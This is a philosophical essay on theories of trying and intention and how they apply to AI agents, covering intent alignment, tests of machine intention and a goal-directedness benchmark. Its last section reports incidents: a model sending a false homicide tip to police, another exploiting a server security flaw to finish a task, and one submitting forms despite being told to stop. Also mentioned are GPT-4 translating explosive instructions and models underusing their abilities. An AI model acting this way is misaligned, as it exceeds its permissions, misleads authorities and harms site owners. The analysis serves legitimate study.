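People who intend to do something but are doing nothing about it are also a problem. A woman who intends to fly to Vancouver next week still intends to while she is asleep. Russell counts working out the means and avoiding conflicting plans as preparatory steps, but she does neither while asleep. The idea of immaturity is meant to cover her, since a tadpole can also rest. But when a tadpole rests, its body continues to exist, whereas what continues in the sleeping woman seems to be a state of mind.

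*Disjunctivism about Intending* explains intention through intentional action. When someone acts with the intention of raising his arm, he is either raising it intentionally or performing some kind of failed intentional raising, and the two cases have no state of intention in common. The view takes its name from a theory of perception on which seeing something and hallucinating it may be indistinguishable to the person but share no experience.

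One argument for it concerns sudden acts, such as catching a ball that flies past. The catcher has no plan, and if his first grab fails he may not look for another way to get the ball. Unconscious mechanisms control his arm movement. *Disjunctivism about Intending* concludes that no plan-like intention guides such acts. This is a fair objection to a theory on which every intention works like a plan. But Adams and Mele need only a state that sets the goal and controls the movement, and someone can have a goal for half a second without planning what to do if he misses.

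Another argument, from Richard Holton, is that intentional action has no separable components, because combining the mental element of one intentional action with the surroundings of another can produce a case in which nobody acts intentionally. But Adams also requires that the mental element cause the rest in the right way, and there is no reason to expect that causal connection to hold when the two elements come from different cases.

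Landry's patient is a harder case for the disjunctive view. If a healthy man and a paralysed man both set out to raise an arm, the only difference between them may be in a nerve leading to the muscle. It is hard to believe that a difference in that nerve means the two men had no intention in common when they started.

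## What each account requires of an artificial agent

Adams and Mele hoped for a model of goal-directed behaviour that would fit different types of systems, but their exchange about trying deals with people, apart from some remarks on infants and animals. Unless a source is named, the conclusions about machines below are inferences that neither of them drew in that exchange.

### Thermostats and machines that learn

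Suppose a thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on a heater that has run out of fuel, and the room stays cold. Some people would say the thermostat tried to warm the room.

Adams's early paper "A Goal-State Theory of Function Attributions" (1979) sets three conditions for a goal-directed system. The system must represent its goal, it must receive information about its own state and output, and what it does next must depend causally on that information in a way that brings it closer to the goal. A thermostat plausibly meets all three, since its setting represents a temperature the room may not have reached. A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom every time, but it fails the first condition because it has no representation of the bottom.

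Adams later held that an action is intentional only if the state that sets its goal is an intention. This adds a lot to what an agent needs because, in his view, an agent that has intentions also has beliefs and desires.

Dretske's account of belief gives one reason to think that a thermostat has no beliefs. The metal strip inside it bends as the room cools, so the strip carries information about the temperature. But the installer made use of that information by wiring the strip to the heater, and the thermostat did not learn anything. A person who wants a warm room can also shut a window or light a fire, while the thermostat's setting can only switch the heater on or off.

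Under both the component view and the causal view, the thermostat did not try to warm the room if it has no intentions or desires. Ludwig would agree, since he holds that trying means doing something with an intention.

Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it difficult to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Patrick Butlin tries to give part of such an account for machines. In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, receives rewards for some of them, and changes to earn more. Butlin argues that such systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. He adds that systems that use a model of their surroundings to look ahead can do something we could reasonably call acting for reasons.

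This kind of training is more like the learning of Dretske's rat than like an installer's wiring of a thermostat. An internal state comes to produce an output partly because that output earned a reward in the conditions that the state indicated. So if Dretske is right about the rat, a trained network can meet a condition that the thermostat does not. An experimenter chose the rat's rewards, just as developers chose the network's, so the developers' role is a weak objection to the comparison. A better objection is that language models get much of what they know by learning to predict text, before any training with rewards, and it is less clear how Dretske's account applies to that earlier learning.

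Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024) treats agency as a profile with several dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct effects on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. A chess program could score high on planning and low on autonomy. Profiles are a sensible way to compare systems, but we can't tell from a profile whether a system tried to do a particular thing on a particular occasion.

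### When a language-model agent tries

A language-model agent runs a language model in a loop. The model writes a command, such as one to open a web page, and a program carries it out. The program returns the result as text, which the model reads before writing its next command. Suppose a user asks such an agent to download a report. The link is dead, and the agent searches two other sites without finding a copy. The accounts differ over what must be true for the agent to have tried to download the report.

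| Account | The agent tried to download the report if ... | Its trying consists of ... |
|---|---|---|
| Component view | an intention or desire to download it caused and guided the search | that intention or desire, and the search it caused |
| Causal view with the same requirement | an intention or desire to download it caused and guided the search | the search |
| Ludwig's deflationary account | it did something with the intention of downloading it | nothing, since there are no tryings |
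| Trying without a desire or intention to succeed | it searched because it treated searching as a way to download it, whatever its motive | either of the first two answers, or neither |

The accounts in the first two rows set the same condition, so they classify every machine the same way. They differ only on whether the state behind the search is part of the trying.

Some cases can arise only with machines. For example, an operator can replace the model halfway through a task, so that a different network reads the record of the search and writes the remaining commands. If the intention was a state of the first network, the component theorist has to decide whether an attempt can survive the replacement of one of its parts, and the causal theorist has to decide whether it can continue with a new cause. Both could say that it can, since a ship can survive the replacement of a plank and a fire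 can keep burning after someone changes the fuel. Either theorist could instead count two attempts, but neither has a reason to say that there was no attempt.

The mental state an account requires does affect whether an agent counts as trying. Suppose developers train a model with a grader that gives points for a thorough search and nothing extra for finding the answer. The resulting agent searches well and checks each candidate, but, as with Belton, the indifferent chess player, nothing in it favours success over failure. According to Adams, it is only going through the motions. If Mele is right about Belton, it can be trying to find the answer.

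Mele's view seems easier for a machine to satisfy, because it is easier to show that something in an agent represents a goal and guides its search than to show that the agent wants to reach the goal. Mele's examples remove the need for a desire to succeed, but Belton still wants his fifty dollars, and the other indifferent agents all want something too. A machine would likewise need something to move it to try, and a trained tendency to follow instructions might be enough. Whether such a tendency is a desire depends on whether "desire" covers motivation of any kind, which was already unclear in the human case.

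Ruben's conditional account would be unusually easy to test here, because one could restore the dead link and rerun the agent from the same point to see whether it downloads the report. But Ruben also requires the download to be intentional, and the rerun wouldn't show whether it was.

### Alignment as trying

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a widely used definition of alignment based on trying. An AI is aligned with an operator, H, if it is "trying to do what H wants it to do". He compares such an AI to a human assistant who does their best for an employer and sometimes gets things wrong. The definition separates an AI's aims from its competence, so an AI that buys apples because it wrongly thinks the operator wants them is still aligned.

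In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano called this property intent alignment and said that a system is misaligned if it is not trying to do what we want. That description fits both a system that is trying to do something else, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and a system that isn't trying to do anything. The same contrast appears in a February 2026 research summary on the *Alignment Science Blog* of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The question there is whether AI systems that fail will be pursuing goals we did not intend or taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal.

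The dispute about desire matters to Christiano's definition, but whether an intention is part of the trying or its cause does not. If Adams is right, an aligned AI must want to do what its operator wants, whereas if Mele is right, an AI could meet the definition while being as indifferent to the operator's wishes as Belton is to chess. An operator would have reason to worry about such an AI, because its good behaviour would depend on an unrelated motive that could disappear. So on Mele's account, we need to know both that an AI is trying to do what we want and why it is trying.

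### A definition of intention for machines

Christiano's definition is useful only if people can find out what an AI is trying to do. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a test for a related notion, the intention with which an agent acts. They distinguish this from an intention as a mental state.

Their basic idea is that an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for it if that other action were certain to produce the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy his neighbour's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would be just as happy to leave the garage alone, so he intends to collect the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still have a reason to start the fire, so he does not intend to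 destroy the car.

People often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough on its own. A donor may give to charity to help others, to impress her friends and to pay less tax. The full definition handles this by looking for the smallest set of outcomes that would make the alternative just as good. Giving also puts her on a mailing list, but that outcome stays out of the set because it gives her no reason to donate. In simplified notation, the main condition is:

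E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed]

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule that maps its observations to its actions, and π′ is an alternative policy. E[U] is the agent's expected utility. Y is the set of intended outcomes, held at the values they would have had under π. The definition also limits Y to the circumstances in which the agent's choice makes a difference. So a recommendation algorithm does not intend its user to keep watching when he has fallen asleep with the app on.

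Nobody can simply read a neural network's beliefs and utilities from its inner workings, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which we bring about an outcome ourselves and see whether the system changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the system would maximise expected utility under every such intervention and would switch policies only for a strict gain.

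They apply the behavioural version to agents that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent had trained with coins in many places and changed its route when researchers moved the coin, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

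They also tested GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. When instructed to make a user say "banana", it kept hinting at the fruit after the user said "apple" and stopped once the user said "banana". But the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused the same request when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user, but the added remark may just have made the danger more obvious.

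Ward and colleagues admit that the behavioural version covers a very broad range of systems. It may even cover a thermostat, which leaves the heater off if a log fire is already keeping the room at 20 degrees. The thermostat's policy doesn't change with the temperature, but this doesn't distinguish it from GPT-4, whose network was also the same in both cases and only received different text. Ward and colleagues respond to the concern about breadth by saying that it is more appropriate to speak of intentions the better a system fits the model of a rational agent, which makes having an intention partly a matter of degree.

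Belton's case shows a more important limitation of the definition for our purposes. Suppose that Brett, who is paying him to try, will reveal the solution in five minutes whatever Belton does. Belton would still be worse off sitting back, because he would lose the fifty dollars. So he does not intend the solution in Ward and colleagues' sense, although he is trying to find it. They say that their definition requires intended outcomes to be desired. It is therefore closer to a test for wanting than for trying, and a machine that fails it for some goal may still be trying to achieve that goal.

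### Doubts about machine intentions

Ward and colleagues cite Murray Shanahan, who warns against using words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends" in ways that make AI systems seem human. Others doubt that language models are agents. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and two colleagues argued in *Science* in 2025 that large AI models are cultural and social technologies, more like libraries or markets than individual minds.

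On that view, a model that writes "I'll look for another copy" is reproducing a pattern in human writing. This is a strong point about a model's statements about itself, because human writing is full of such sentences, but it is a weaker point about the agent in our example. After the first link failed, the agent went to two other sites, and the results of each search affected what it did next. An account of its behaviour has to explain this sensitivity to the goal, however we interpret the sentence that came with it.

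A related question is who would have the intention. Anthropic's blog also describes a perspective on which Claude is something like a character in a story that an AI generates. When a novelist writes that a murderer tries to hide the weapon, nobody is trying to hide a weapon. But if a character can send commands to a browser, a story about someone downloading a report may put an actual report on a disk. We can then ask what guided the commands without first deciding whether the network or the character guided them.

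Research on human decisions makes it less persuasive for a sceptic to object that a real intention is a particular state inside the agent and that nobody has found one in a language model. In *Pluralistic Attitude-Explanation and the Mechanisms of Intentional Action*, Burnston examines the standard picture, on which a reasoning system forms an intention and passes it to the motor system. This picture would lead us to expect a place in the brain where the handover happens, but neuroscientists have found abstract states that precede actions in many brain areas and at many different times.

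Burnston also discusses how an intention could select a movement. An intention to grasp some ice cream leaves open whether it is in a cone or a bowl, and so which grip to use. He prefers models in which perceived objects call up possible actions, which compete until one wins. Deliberate thoughts can influence the competition but do not determine its outcome. He concludes that several states each do part of what philosophers expect of an intention, but none does all of it.

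Burnston is writing about people, but his conclusion makes it harder to insist that a machine must have a single state of intention. An agent's goal might depend partly on the user's instruction, partly on a plan the model has written, and partly on activity in the network. The sceptic can fairly reply that we are confident people have intentions and are looking for what realises them, whereas it is an open question whether machines have any. But the lack of a single inner state cannot settle that question.

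This also weakens the contrast between part and cause. If several states perform the functions of an intention at different times, some may come before the attempt and others may operate only during it. A theorist could then treat some as causes of the trying and others as parts of it.

### How much of its ability a model uses

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, defines goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. The researchers tried to measure this tendency separately from success, because a weak model may do its best and fail.

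Eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were tested on tasks with simulated blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the readings were noisy, so it needed several to get a good estimate. In the other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks between two towers of similar height, then build those towers despite random errors and distractions, and finally do the same without knowing the blocks' heights in advance. Each model did each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

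The researchers also tested the skills separately, for instance by asking a model only to estimate the height of one block. From these results they simulated how well the model would do on the whole task if it used its skills fully. The score is:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (full-ability result − random result)

For example, suppose two randomly chosen blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, and a model that fully used its measuring skill would average 17 cm. If the model actually averages 16.5 cm, its score is 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75. A score of 1 means the model fully used its abilities, even if better measuring skills would have produced a taller tower.

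Most of the models scored below 1 on some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1, and it was uncertain whether they fell below it at all on the tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking any. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved results somewhat, and telling it that its answer did not matter made them worse. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about today's agents, but the same method could be used to test newer ones.

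The score comes closest to measuring how hard a model tries, provided that the model is trying at all. Someone who measures each block once and stacks the two that seem tallest is trying to build a tall tower, though not as hard as he could. Ludwig's test for sham attempts suggests a stricter verdict on Gemini 1.5 Pro. On this test, someone who is trying will normally take the means he believes to be best, and Gemini had described a better method but did not use it. It may have been trying to make two roughly equal towers, but probably not to make them as equal as possible.

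The score does not measure how much an agent wants to achieve the goal. If Brett paid Belton to build towers as well as he could, an indifferent Belton might score 1, while someone who loved tall towers but found measuring tedious might score 0.6. Everitt and colleagues also point out that they measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions. A model with a low score may therefore be working hard towards a different goal. If its training favoured short answers, for example, a model that stops measuring early may be fully using its abilities to be brief. The study therefore gives evidence about effort towards an assigned goal, which supports cautious conclusions about trying.

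### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on things its models had done on real websites. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". Its instructions told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out sending forms. On a page about the homicide, it filled in the tip form, writing that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. The page did not describe any suspect.

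The model sent the form with false information in it. The police found the message in the website's records, marked as spam, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

Whether "tried to" applies to the model depends on what we say it tried to do. If models like this can try to do anything, it tried to carry out an example task by sending the form, since that is what it was instructed to do and what its commands were directed at. Whether it tried to deceive the police is a separate question. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported that it "appears to have tried to communicate a bogus tip to authorities". According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic's reading is that the model seemed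 to be making up example content and was not attempting to deceive anyone, though Anthropic added that its view might change with further analysis.

This is like the question of whether Dave threw out his cigarettes to quit smoking or to protest against the manufacturer. The same completed form could belong to either attempt. Evidence that the model tried to deceive would include signs that it judged its work by whether a police officer would be deceived, such as a plan to make the story believable. In the message, however, the model referred to a description that the page did not contain and asked the police to get in touch, although it had left the contact fields blank. These mistakes suggest that it was not trying to deceive, but a clumsy deceiver could also make them, so they are only modest evidence for Anthropic's reading.

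Another case in the report gives much better evidence of trying. Claude Mythos Preview was using a university's online tool for a calculation when the tool returned an error. The model searched the site, found a security flaw, and used it to run commands on the server and finish the calculation. Changing methods to get past an obstacle is how something behaves when a goal is guiding it. Anthropic calls this pattern "persistence". The record supports saying that the model was trying to finish the calculation and exploited the flaw as a means to that end.

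Nothing in the published accounts of the tip suggests that the model sent the form by mistake, which gives some support to saying that it intended to send it. But sending a form does not always show an intention to send it. In a separate test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to stop before the final submission but submitted the form several times, because it expected another confirmation page. If that explanation is right, it intended to press the button but not to make a final submission, and it may even have been trying to follow the instruction to stop.

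The Russian-language article *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that a model's own explanations are not enough to establish its motives reliably. Rerunning the task would provide better evidence. For example, one could give the model the police page again with a notice that the form is a practice copy nobody will read. If it still filled in the form the same way, that would count against the idea that it was trying to mislead the police. If it stopped, the result would be harder to interpret, as Ward and colleagues' example of the translated instructions shows.

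The record does not support saying that the model wanted the police to believe the story. It supports saying that the model wanted to complete the task only if any state that moves a system to act counts as a desire. It does not support saying so in the narrower sense, in which Belton does not want to solve his chess problem, because an indifferent model could have sent the same message.

On Adams's 1994 account, the model can't have tried to send the tip unless it wanted to send it, whereas Mele's account allows trying without wanting. The law raises a similar question about mental states. According to Geo News, knowingly giving the police a false report is a misdemeanour in Pennsylvania, but the statute applies to "a person". Even if it applied to machines, a prosecutor would have to show that the model knew the tip it sent was false.
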